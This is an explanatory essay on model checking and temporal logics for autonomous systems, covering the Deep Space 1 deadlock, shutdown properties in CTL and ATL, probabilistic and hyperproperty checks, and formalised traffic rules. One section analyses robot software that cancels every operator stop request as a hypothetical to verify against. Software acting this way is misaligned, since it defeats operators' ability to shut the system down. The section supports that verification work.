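The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday 17 May 1999, and a telemetry packet confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The scenario was to last two days and included photographing asteroids, running the ion engine and coping with simulated failures. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the operators could see that the Remote Agent had failed to order the engine to stop thrusting. The executive was blocked, although the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The spacecraft was 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, 2001).

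The operators used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, then stopped the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had traced the fault to a missing critical section in the code that executed plans. Two tasks were involved, which can be called A and B. Task A waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2, while B depended on event 2 and produced event 1. They could block each other as follows:

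1. A compares the counts for event 1, finds no change and decides to sleep.
2. Before A is asleep, B signals event 1. The signal wakes nothing.
3. A goes to sleep.
4. B finds no new event 2 and goes to sleep too.

This is the same error as the daemon's, with a worse consequence. The daemon could recover at the next event from any source, but here A and B could be woken only by each other.

The team designed a new six-hour scenario for the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives and prepared a patch. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. Based on experience on the ground, they considered a second deadlock very unlikely, and the team prepared a procedure in case one occurred. The scenario ran on Friday without another deadlock and achieved the remaining objectives.

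Nayak and colleagues write that the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on various test computers on the ground without a deadlock. If 3,000 independent races pass without a failure, the probability of failure per race is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But this bound holds only for races under the same conditions, and Havelund and colleagues note that scheduling is highly sensitive to factors such as the operating system and the other tasks running. The managers' estimate for the second scenario relied on the same ground runs, in which the first deadlock had never occurred.

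### A weekend experiment

The verification group at Ames heard about the failure and offered to help. On Friday the flight team gave the group the executive's source code without revealing where the error was, as a challenge to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group gave itself the weekend to find the error, because the flight team would be back on Monday and might influence the result.

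The group split into a front-end team and a back-end team. The front-end team read the code and by Saturday afternoon had picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. It gave these to the back-end team and explained the data structures, but did not say where it suspected the error. The back-end team spent most of its time understanding the code, then wrote an abstract model of it in Java. Java PathFinder, a program the group had begun to develop after the 1997 study, translated the model into PROMELA. By Sunday morning SPIN had found the deadlock that had happened in flight. SPIN checks for deadlocks by default, so the team did not need to write a temporal formula.

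The experiment was less blind than its design suggests. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide what to model. Once they had a particular fragment in mind, abstracting it took about two hours. The weekend is therefore good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of concurrent code, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the deadlock by searching the whole executive without a hint.

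Pecheur answers in the slides that verification had found the error "two years ago". The 1997 study had found the pattern, but it could not have found the deadlock itself, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. The study was also meant to evaluate the technique, and the group had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the entire executive. Nevertheless, the group had reported its findings before the deadlock occurred. An abstract of its April 1998 report, in an archive kept by the software repository Netlib, already mentions five errors, four of them important.

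### What the model left out

The programmers said that testing would probably not have located the errors SPIN found. Nobody tested this claim, but the flight supports it for one kind of error. Testing did find many other errors: Nayak and colleagues report over 800 bugs in six months, and Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months. The two papers presumably count different things, but both figures are far larger than the five errors SPIN found. Model checking found a few errors that depend on timing, which ordinary tests cannot control.

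It also found them early, when they were easier to fix. From January 1999 a board had to approve every change to the Remote Agent's code, because each change meant repeating tests and there was less and less time to do so. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. If somebody had discovered the deadlock a month before the flight, the board might have preferred to leave the code alone and avoid the situation that triggered it.

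The study's weak point is that the group simplified the Lisp code into a model informally, without proving that the model kept all of the code's errors. Every error SPIN found in the model was also an error in the Lisp code. But Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification may have removed other errors, so a requirement that holds in the model may still fail in the program.

An abstraction can also introduce errors. To keep the number of states small, the event counter in the weekend's Java model returned to 0 after 2. If three events arrive between two comparisons, this counter has the same value as before, and a task may go to sleep despite the new events. The real counter would have a different value, so SPIN could have reported a deadlock that the real program cannot reach.

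The group later built a tool that removes the counters more safely, using a method called predicate abstraction. The tool replaces the numbers with true-or-false statements, such as "A's stored count equals the current count". If this statement is true and an event adds one to the current count, it becomes false. If it was already false, the abstract program may not contain enough information to determine whether the counts now match, so the model checker tries both possibilities. An automatic prover works out how each event changes the statements.

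Every run of the original code then has a counterpart in the abstract program, so a requirement that holds on every run of the abstract program also holds on every run of the original code. A counterexample still needs checking, since it may use a combination of guesses that the real counts rule out. The user also has to choose useful statements, because a poor choice produces an abstract program too crude to prove anything. Here the original code was the group's handwritten Java model, so the guarantee did not cover the Lisp code on the spacecraft.

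### Robot software today

Many models of robot software are still small. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) checks a group of robots that share a space divided into grid cells. The robots use ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, and are modelled in Timed Rebeca, a language for describing components that exchange messages. In three configurations, the model checker examined every reachable state, between 15,747 and 20,554 in each, and found that the requirements held. These counts are well within the range of the Remote Agent models. In other configurations, the model checker predicted problems such as collisions and congestion, which then occurred when the researchers ran the ROS 2 code in simulation.

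According to the study, its model is valid only if a robot cannot cross a whole cell between two scans of its surroundings. Otherwise, the model would omit the robot's presence in that cell. With cells 50 cm wide and five scans per second, for example, the speed limit would be 2.5 m/s. A faster robot could collide with another even if the model checker had found every run of the model safe.

Some newer tools avoid the hand translation that took up so much of the 1997 study. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) starts from a behaviour tree, a diagram of the order in which a robot should try its possible actions. The engineer writes the tree and its LTL or CTL requirements in one language. BehaVerify translates them for a model checker called nuXmv and can also generate a Python or Haskell program from the same tree. Applying the model checker's result to the program still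 depends on both translations being correct. Serbinowska and colleagues report using the tool on several autonomous robots.

This does not help with code that already exists. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that automatically builds models from existing system code. Across 14 systems, none of them robotic, the tool reported 136 bugs. It reproduced all of them in the real code and wrote tests that demonstrate 134; the surrounding system masked the effects of the other two. One bug was a deadlock that had been in the code for at least five years. Like the Remote Agent's deadlock, it involved a sleeping thread that did not wake when it should have. Reproducing each violation in the code exposes false alarms caused by an inaccurate model, but it cannot reveal errors missing from the model, because the model checker reports no violation for them.

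## Safety properties that no single run can show

SPIN proved that the Remote Agent's code was faulty by producing one bad run. A single bad run is always enough to refute an LTL formula, because a system satisfies the formula only if all its runs do. Some safety requirements cannot be refuted this way. Suppose an operator must always be able to shut a robot down by pressing a button. If nobody presses it, the robot's log looks the same whether or not the button works.

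### Whether shutdown stays possible

In CTL this requirement is AG EF off, which means that from every state the robot can reach, some run leads to a state in which it is off. The press interlock's requirement that a return to idle stay possible has the same form. We can prove that LTL cannot express it with two small models that both start in the on state.

- In model 1, the robot can stay on or go from on to off, and off is permanent.
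- Model 2 lacks the transition from on to off, so the robot stays on forever.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF off, which model 1 satisfies and model 2 violates. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to it. Every run of model 1 would then satisfy φ, including the run in which the robot stays on forever. That is the only run of model 2, so model 2 would also satisfy φ, and therefore AG EF off, which contradicts the fact that it violates AG EF off.

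The argument applies to any deletion of transitions that leaves every state with a successor. The remaining runs are a subset of the old ones, so every LTL formula that held before still holds. If disconnecting the off switch only removes transitions, checking the LTL specifications that the robot met before cannot detect the change. The formula F off does not help, because it requires the robot to be off at some point on every run, which even model 1 violates.

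CTL cannot express some properties that LTL can. Suppose a drone sits on dock A. It may stay there forever, or it may take off once, fly to dock B and remain there. Every run satisfies the LTL formula FG docked. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG docked, is false because on the run where the drone stays at dock A forever, it could still take off at any point. No other CTL formula captures FG docked, so neither logic contains the other, though CTL* contains both.

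These limits affect engineers who use TLA+, a specification language based on a linear-time logic of Lamport's. In September 2026 the inventor of the coding tool Claude Code mentioned that an AI model had used TLA+ to find race conditions, and many people concluded that formal methods would make AI-written software reliable. Wayne, who has taught and promoted TLA+ for years, wrote *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) to calm the enthusiasm. He points out that TLA+ can check only properties that are true of every individual behaviour (his word for a run), so it cannot check that something is possible, such as that a player can win a game. Some other limits he lists apply to TLA+ but not to linear-time logic in general. For example, TLA+ cannot directly express "the computer turns on within ten steps", but LTL can, using nested Xs.

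One way around the limit on possibility, from the mailing-list thread *TLC reports that "temporal properties were violated"* (2025), is to claim that the system never terminates and let TLC refute the claim with a run that does. This shows that the system can terminate from a starting state, but not that it can terminate from every state it reaches. Helwer (2026), in *Can we have reachability properties in TLA⁺?*, describes how TLC could check the stronger claim. After exploring the whole state graph, it would search backwards from the states in which the robot is off, as CTL model checkers already do for EF, and report any state that the search does not reach.

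Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties*, which Helwer dates to 1998, shows that one can also prove possibility within a linear-time logic. One chooses a fairness assumption that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy, then proves that every fair run satisfies GF off. Every finite trace then has a fair continuation in which the robot is eventually off, so shutdown was possible when the trace ended. For model 1, one can assume that if the robot has infinitely many chances to turn off, it takes one. The proof correctly fails for model 2, because a robot that never has a chance to turn off satisfies the assumption while staying on forever.

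Lamport saw possibility mainly as a sanity check on a model. In a later note, *Proving Possibility Properties*, he explains that the designer of a cash machine does not have to guarantee that users can press a button. But a model in which nobody can press it is wrong, even though it satisfies every rule about what happens after a press. For a shutdown button, the possibility is part of the requirement, and even AG EF off is too weak.

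### Whether the operator can force a shutdown

Suppose the robot has three states:

- In working, the operator can leave the robot alone or press stop, which leads to asked.
- In asked, the robot's software can switch the robot off or cancel the request, which leads back to working.
- In off, the robot stays off.

This robot satisfies AG EF off because the operator may press stop and the software may comply. But the software may also cancel every request and keep the robot running forever. The formula still holds because the E in EF off covers the choices of everyone in the model, including the software that the operator is trying to stop.

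Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), separate these choices. Their models have several players, and the moves of all the players together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that picks a player's move from the history so far. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the players in the set A have strategies that make ψ true on every resulting run, whatever the other players do. CTL's E is the special case in which A contains all the players, and CTL's A is the case in which the set is empty. The stronger shutdown requirement is

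AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off.

In Alur and colleagues' terms, CTL expresses "collaborative possibility", and their logic, ATL, adds "adversarial possibility". The difference matters even when the software is not hostile, because a bug that cancels every request has the same effect as deliberate obstruction.

To check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, the algorithm starts with the set {off} and repeatedly adds the states from which the operator can force the next state into the set. In the table, the rewired robot has a stop button that cuts the power directly, so the state asked leads only to off.

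| Round | EF off | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, rewired robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | off | off | off |
| 1 | off, asked | off | off, asked |
| 2 | off, asked, working | off | off, asked, working |

An engineer who cannot rewire the robot might instead assume that the software does not refuse stop requests forever. The form of this assumption matters. Alur and colleagues show this with a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing. Under strong fairness, software that receives infinitely many stop requests must grant one, so the operator can force a shutdown by pressing stop at every opportunity. Weak fairness requires the software to comply only if, from some point on, a request is always pending. The software can satisfy weak fairness by cancelling each request at once, because no request then stays pending.

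ATL can also express whether a state is recoverable. The formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬collision is true in exactly those states from which the controller can avoid a collision whatever its surroundings do. When players move at the same time, one player may be unable to force an outcome even though no other player can prevent it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, each picks a side at the same moment, and they collide if they pick the same side. Neither robot can guarantee a safe pass or a collision on its own, but the two can guarantee a safe pass by coordinating.

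If ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true, it follows only that the operator has a strategy that guarantees the system will eventually be off. A strategy in ATL may depend on the system's complete history, but a real operator may not even know which mode the software is in. The operator may also fail to find the strategy or choose not to follow it.

### How likely a failure is

A requirement that forbids every possible collision may be impossible to meet if parts can fail at random. Probabilistic CTL replaces A and E with a bound on probability. Its models give each transition a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions from any one state add up to 1. For example,

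P≥0.99[G≤100 safe]

means that with a probability of at least 99%, the system is safe throughout the next 100 steps.

Suppose a robot is safe now and has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step. The probability that it completes n steps without failing is 0.9999ⁿ.

| Steps | No failure | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
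| 100,000 | 0.0045% | 99.9955% |

The formula is true for 100 steps but false for 101. At one step per second, the robot reaches 10,000 steps in under three hours. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it would need a failure chance of about one in a million per step.

As n grows, 0.9999ⁿ approaches 0, so the robot has zero probability of staying safe forever. The same is true of any constant chance of failure above zero. It can also be true when the chance of failure falls over time. If the chance at step n is 1/(10,000 + n), the probability of surviving m steps is 10,000/(10,000 + m), which also approaches 0. But if the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves at every step, the chances add up to 2 in 10,000, so the robot stays safe forever with a probability of at least 99.98%.

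These results assume that failures at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that one robot in 100 has a defect that gives it a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each step, and the others never fail. A robot picked at random again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at its first step. But its chance of failing within 10,000 steps is only about 1%, because only the defective robots can fail. A measured failure rate for one step therefore does not determine the risk over a long mission.

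A run can also be possible but have probability zero. If a system has a constant chance of failure at each step, the CTL formula EG safe is true because one possible run contains no failure, although that run has probability zero. If the software complies with each shutdown request with probability ½ and the operator keeps asking, AF off is false because the software might cancel every request. But P≥1[F off] is true because the probability of cancelling n requests in a row is (½)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows.

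A model checker finds such probabilities by solving equations. Suppose each request leads to a shutdown with probability 0.9, a cancellation with probability 0.09, and a permanent jam with probability 0.01. If the operator asks again after every cancellation, the probability x of an eventual shutdown satisfies

x = 0.9 + 0.09x,

so x = 0.9/0.91, or about 98.9%. The robot satisfies P≥0.98[F off] but not P≥0.99[F off]. It also violates AG EF off, because of the jam.

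There is generally one unknown for each state, so a model with a million states has a million unknowns. If the model also includes choices with no known probabilities, such as those of pedestrians, the bound has to hold for every way of making them. Each way produces a separate set of equations, but standard algorithms find the worst choice in each state without listing every combination. *Using formal methods to reason about probabilistic systems*, a forum post about adding probabilities to TLC, calls the scaling "pretty horrifying" because of these separate sets, which is too pessimistic about how many have to be considered.

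### What two runs reveal together

A delivery robot carries either medicine or groceries, and its owner wants to keep the load secret from thieves. Anyone in the street can see whether the robot drives slowly or at normal speed. Consider two runs to the same address:

- Run A: the robot carries medicine and drives slowly throughout.
- Run B: the robot carries groceries and drives at normal speed throughout.

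Each run is acceptable alone. Run A could come from a robot that always drives slowly, and run B from a robot that always drives at normal speed. Both robots keep the secret. Any LTL formula that accepts them both must be true of runs A and B, so it also accepts a robot whose only runs are A and B. That robot reveals its load to anyone who knows how it works.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a concept for requirements of this kind. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's runs is one of those sets. Whether a run is acceptable can therefore depend on which other runs the system can produce.

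Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extend LTL with variables for runs. In their logic, HyperLTL, ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "for some run π". A subscript shows which run a proposition refers to. The robot's rule is

∀π ∀π′. (address_π = address_π′) → G(slow_π ↔ slow_π′).

The formula requires any two runs that start with the same address to have the same speed at every position. It does not mention the load, so the speeds must match even when the loads differ. Runs A and B violate this requirement.

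This form of secrecy, observational determinism, forbids a robot from choosing its speed at random, even if the choice has nothing to do with the load. A more permissive rule, generalised noninterference, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret input of one and the public behaviour of the other. A robot that may drive at either speed with either load satisfies it. But if a programmer removes some of the choices, so that the robot drives slowly with medicine and at normal speed with groceries, its speed reveals the load, even though its runs are a subset of the old ones. Removing runs can therefore break the requirement, as it can with AG EF off. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Removing runs cannot break observational determinism, because any two runs that remain already agreed.

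A robot can leak information even when its set of runs is intact. Suppose it drives slowly on 99% of its trips with medicine and 1% of its trips with groceries. It satisfies the permissive rule because both speeds are possible with either load. But if the loads are equally common, a thief who sees the robot driving slowly can be 99% sure that it carries medicine. Detecting this leak requires a logic that can express probabilities as well as comparisons between runs. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proposes one.

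Requirements on averages over all runs are hyperproperties too. Suppose a robot's mean response time to a stop command must be below one second over all runs. If 99 of 100 equally likely runs have a response time of 0.5 seconds and the other has 20 seconds, the mean is about 0.7 seconds and the robot passes. The 20-second delay may still cause an accident, so a safety engineer would normally want a limit on every response time as well.

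Wayne's example of a hyperproperty is a phone whose energy-saving mode must never use more energy than its normal mode for the same sequence of actions. Showing that a phone breaks this rule takes two runs with the same actions, one in each mode. Wayne says that TLA+ cannot naturally check such a rule, but he mentions a workaround called self-composition. The engineer puts two copies of the phone into one model, gives them the same actions but different modes, and records the energy each has used. The comparison is then an ordinary invariant of the combined model. Schneider reports in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* that self-composition in TLA can handle all the security hyperproperties he and his collaborators had seen. The limit Wayne describes therefore applies to properties written about the original model, and engineers can avoid much of it by suitably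 enlarging the model.

### The cost of checking

The table gives the cost of checking a finite model in which every player knows the full state and there are no fairness assumptions.

| Logic | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | AG EF off | Linear in the model and in the formula |
| ATL | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | Linear in the model and in the formula |
| ATL*, which allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(GF request → GF grant) | Doubly exponential time |
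| Probabilistic CTL | P≥0.99[F off] | Polynomial in the model |
| HyperLTL with only ∀ | Observational determinism | Polynomial in the model |
| HyperLTL with ∀ and then ∃ | Generalised noninterference | In the 2014 prototype, exponential in the model and doubly exponential in the formula |

Checking whether the operator can force a shutdown therefore takes little more computation than checking whether a shutdown is possible. But Alur and colleagues show that if the operator sees only part of the state, checking ATL is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

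HyperLTL formulas are hard to check when they combine ∀ and ∃. With only ∀, the checker can run copies of the model side by side and look for one bad combination of runs. Two copies at most square the number of states, which is often manageable. If the formula also contains ∃, the checker must show that every run has a suitable partner, and there may be infinitely many runs. Clarkson and colleagues call their prototype impractical for real-world programs.

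Sampling takes less computation because the checker does not have to visit every state. The 2019 method tests hyperproperties on sampled runs and gives a result with a stated statistical confidence. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million missions still takes about three million independent runs without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the Remote Agent's races on the ground. Samples also cannot prove AG EF off, because the robot may be unable to shut down from a state that no sample reached.

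## Deadlines, distances and traffic rules

The safety of a road vehicle depends on seconds and metres, but LTL and CTL measure only in steps. Their operator F ("eventually") sets no limit even on the number of steps, so a car that stops only because it has run into the back of a lorry still satisfies F stopped.

An engineer can write a deadline in LTL with nested X (next) operators, but its meaning depends on how often the car records its state. At 10 states per second, "the car stops within 5 seconds" covers the present state and the next 50. If the rate later rises to 25 states per second, the same formula requires a stop within 2 seconds.

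### Adding seconds and metres

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans published in 1990, attaches a time interval to each operator. F[0,5] stopped is true at time t if the car is stopped at some time between t and t + 5 seconds. G[0,5] stopped requires it to be stopped for that whole period. For φ U[a,b] ψ to be true at t, ψ must be true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ must be true from t until t′. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues give the example slowing U[0,5] stopped in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*. This formula requires the car to slow down continuously and stop within 5 seconds.

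The basic propositions of MTL are still either true or false. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces them with comparisons between measurements and limits, such as gap ≥ 10 or speed < 30. In STL, a speed limit that applies for T seconds is G[0,T](speed < limit). Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed research on formal methods for self-driving cars and found STL was the preferred logic for road rules. One of the main reasons is that STL also defines robustness, a number that measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula.

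### Calculating robustness

The definition follows the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t. In the version that Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, use, with "and", F and G written out:

- ρ(x > c, t) = x(t) − c, where x is a measured quantity and c a limit.
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) is the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t), and ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller.
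- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b, and ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the minimum.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, take each t′ from t + a to t + b and find the smaller of two numbers: ρ(ψ, t′), and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′. The robustness is the maximum of the results.

A positive robustness means that the formula is true, and a negative one means that it is false. If the robustness is exactly 0, the signal is on the boundary and the formula may be either true or false. Since φ → ψ is equivalent to ¬φ ∨ ψ, its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).

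Suppose a car measures the gap to the car in front once a second.

| Second | Gap (m) | Gap − 10 | Largest value of gap − 10 from now to 2 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | +2 | +2 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 11 | +1 | |
| 4 | 12 | +2 | |

"The gap is always at least 10 m" is written G[0,4](gap ≥ 10). Its robustness is −2, the minimum of the third column, because the smallest gap was 2 m too short.

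A more lenient rule lets the gap fall below 10 m as long as it recovers within 2 seconds:

G[0,2](gap < 10 → F[0,2](gap ≥ 10))

At each second, the robustness of the implication is the larger of the current value of gap − 10 and the number in the last column. The window for the last column includes the current second, so the number in that column is already the robustness of the implication. The minimum of +2, +1 and +2 is +1, so the car satisfies this rule. It would still have satisfied the rule if every gap in the recording had been almost 1 m shorter. The outer interval ends at second 2 because a 2-second window starting any later would run past the end of the recording.

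Yamaguchi and colleagues present RTAMT, a software library that performs this calculation on recorded or live signals. It works with Python, the robot framework ROS and the simulation software MATLAB/Simulink. On live signals, it rewrites formulas about the future as formulas about the past. For example, "if there is a request now, a grant follows within 5 seconds" becomes "if there was a request exactly 5 seconds ago, there has been a grant since then", so each result arrives 5 seconds late.

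### What the number hides

A single measurement can determine the whole score. A car with gaps of 12, 8, 8, 8 and 8 m also scores −2 on the first rule, even though it was too close for the last four measurements.

The score can also depend on the choice of units. Suppose a formula requires both a minimum gap and a maximum speed, and a car is 3 m too close and 2 m/s too fast. The robustness is −3, which comes from the gap. If the engineer measures speed in km/h instead, the car is 7.2 km/h too fast, and the robustness becomes −7.2, which comes from the speed violation.

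A system can also score well because it had nothing to do. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider a rule that a grant signal of at least 3 must follow any request signal of at least 3 within 5 seconds. In one of their examples, no request ever reaches 3, so the rule is satisfied with a robustness of +1, which measures only how far the request stayed below its threshold. In another, a request arrives and the grant falls short by 2, but the robustness is only −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is a slightly weaker request. RTAMT therefore offers a variant of STL that separates inputs from outputs and treats the inputs as fixed. The score in the first example is then infinite, which shows that the rule was never tested. In the second it is −2, the amount by which the system's response fell short.

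Finally, a sampled score does not reflect behaviour between measurements. If the gap in the worked example changed at a steady rate from each measurement to the next, it fell below 10 m after 0.67 seconds and returned to 10 m exactly 2 seconds later, so the true score on the recovery rule is 0, not +1. If the gap stayed at 8 m slightly longer before rising to 11 m, the car broke the rule even though the sampled score is still +1. RTAMT's continuous-time mode also gives +1 here because it assumes that each measured value holds until the next one.

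A known limit on how fast the gap can change also limits how far it can dip unseen between measurements. If the gap cannot change faster than 10 m/s, measurements one second apart can miss a dip of up to 5 m below the lower of the two. At ten measurements per second, the missed dip is at most 0.5 m, so a sampled score above +0.5 on the first rule proves that the gap was always at least 10 m, even between measurements. But there is no such limit when another car cuts in, because the gap then jumps to the distance to the new car.

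### From a traffic law to a formula

A fixed gap of 10 m is too simple a rule for road traffic. Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation generally requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty that a car's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations, while the law uses vague concepts such as a safe distance.

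In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translate traffic rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic (MTL). They argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, and that self-driving cars allow greater precision because they record their surroundings. They first collect the relevant laws and court decisions, then restate each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. Finally, they define the concepts the rule uses and write it as an MTL formula.

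Their restatement of the safe-distance rule has two parts. A car must keep enough distance to avoid a collision with any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if that vehicle suddenly stops. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the distance unsafe, the car must restore it within a set time after the cut-in starts, which they set at 3 seconds. With shortened names, the formula is

G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in) → safe_distance).

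Here P means "in the previous state", so cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in is true only at the moment a cut-in starts. O[0,3] means "at some time in the last 3 seconds". The rule therefore applies to any vehicle that is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in during the last 3 seconds.

A cut-in takes time, and the part with P makes the 3 seconds count from its start. A vehicle is cutting in as long as it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the car's lane and is heading towards that lane. If it cuts in from second 10 to second 14, the exception ends at second 13. Without the part with P, the formula would restart the 3 seconds at every moment of the cut-in, and the exception would last until second 17.

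The formula is more lenient than the ordinary-language restatement in one respect: it exempts the car behind after any cut-in, not only one that *causes* the distance to become unsafe. If a vehicle cuts in 200 m ahead, the car behind is still exempt for 3 seconds and may close the gap by any amount during that time without breaking this rule.

The concept safe_distance still needs a number. If v is the car's speed, v′ the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and a′ the strongest braking of each, and t the car's reaction time, the gap must exceed

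v²/2a − v′²/2a′ + vt.

The first two terms are the two stopping distances, calculated as in the example of the car and the lorry, and the last is the distance the car covers before it begins to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car, so it is enough to compare where the two would stop. They set a at 10 m/s², a′ at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is

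45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 m.

This is very short for a human driver. With a reaction time of one second, the same equation gives a gap of 32.1 m. If the vehicle ahead travels at only 25 m/s, the gap must be 24.2 m even with the short reaction time.

### What recorded traffic showed

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on highD, a dataset recorded by drone above German motorways. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds. The table gives the share that did not comply, calculated from the compliance share they report.

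| Requirement | Vehicles in violation |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.08% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 22.08% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 5.07% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.83% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 0.21% |
| Do not stop | 0% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 0% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 0% |
| All eight together | 63.44% |

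Nearly two thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule within a few seconds. The rates for the individual rules add up to 65.27%, only 1.83 points more than the combined rate for breaking any rule, so at most 1.83% of the vehicles broke more than one. If tailgating and speeding were independent, about 8% would have done both. Perhaps drivers close behind another vehicle could not exceed the speed limit.

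The three zeros are weak evidence because the situations these rules forbid did not occur in the recordings. The formulas raised no false alarms, but this does not establish that they would detect a real violation. The 37% is hard to interpret because the formula begins with G, so a driver who was 10 cm too close for a moment counts the same as one who tailgated throughout, and the study does not measure severity. The 37% is probably not due to an unreasonably strict distance, since the assumed reaction time is much shorter than a human driver's.

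Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the approach to intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the safe-distance rule to check driving decisions made by a large language model. It checks the rule separately because a language model may misread a traffic rule in its prompt, and then has to reason about it without help.

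### When rules conflict

A formula that joins all the rules with "and" is useful for judging a recording, but it doesn't help a car decide what to do when the car cannot obey them all. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. A self-driving car can keep to the limit or match the traffic, and either choice may increase the risk of an accident.

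One remedy is to write the exception into the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues do this for hard braking, which they allow if the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead, so the distance rule takes priority over the braking rule. But somebody has to foresee each conflict, and the number of pairs to check grows from 28 with eight rules to 300 with 25. Some conflicts also involve three or more rules.

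### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules without changing them. They used the method on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In a February 2026 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed it into a way of planning a robot's actions.

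In a rulebook, each rule r assigns to every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, which measures how badly x violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. The rulebook also contains a priority relation between the rules. Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each of the three possibilities:

- One rule has priority over another, as avoiding a collision does over using the turn signals correctly.
- Two rules have equal rank, as staying on the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane may have.
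- Two rules are incomparable, as protecting property and protecting animals may be.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a rule of higher priority that x violates less.

*Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (Oxford, 2026), a news report, describes a case in which every action breaks some rule. A pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car, which can brake and risk hitting the person or swerve and risk hitting oncoming traffic. To put numbers on a similar case, suppose the car can swerve into an empty parked van instead of oncoming traffic. Three rules, in order of priority, measure the speed at which the car hits a person, the speed at which it hits a vehicle, and how far it leaves its lane.

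| Manoeuvre | Impact with a person (m/s) | Impact with a vehicle (m/s) | Outside the lane (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake and steer slightly | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Brake and swerve into the van | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

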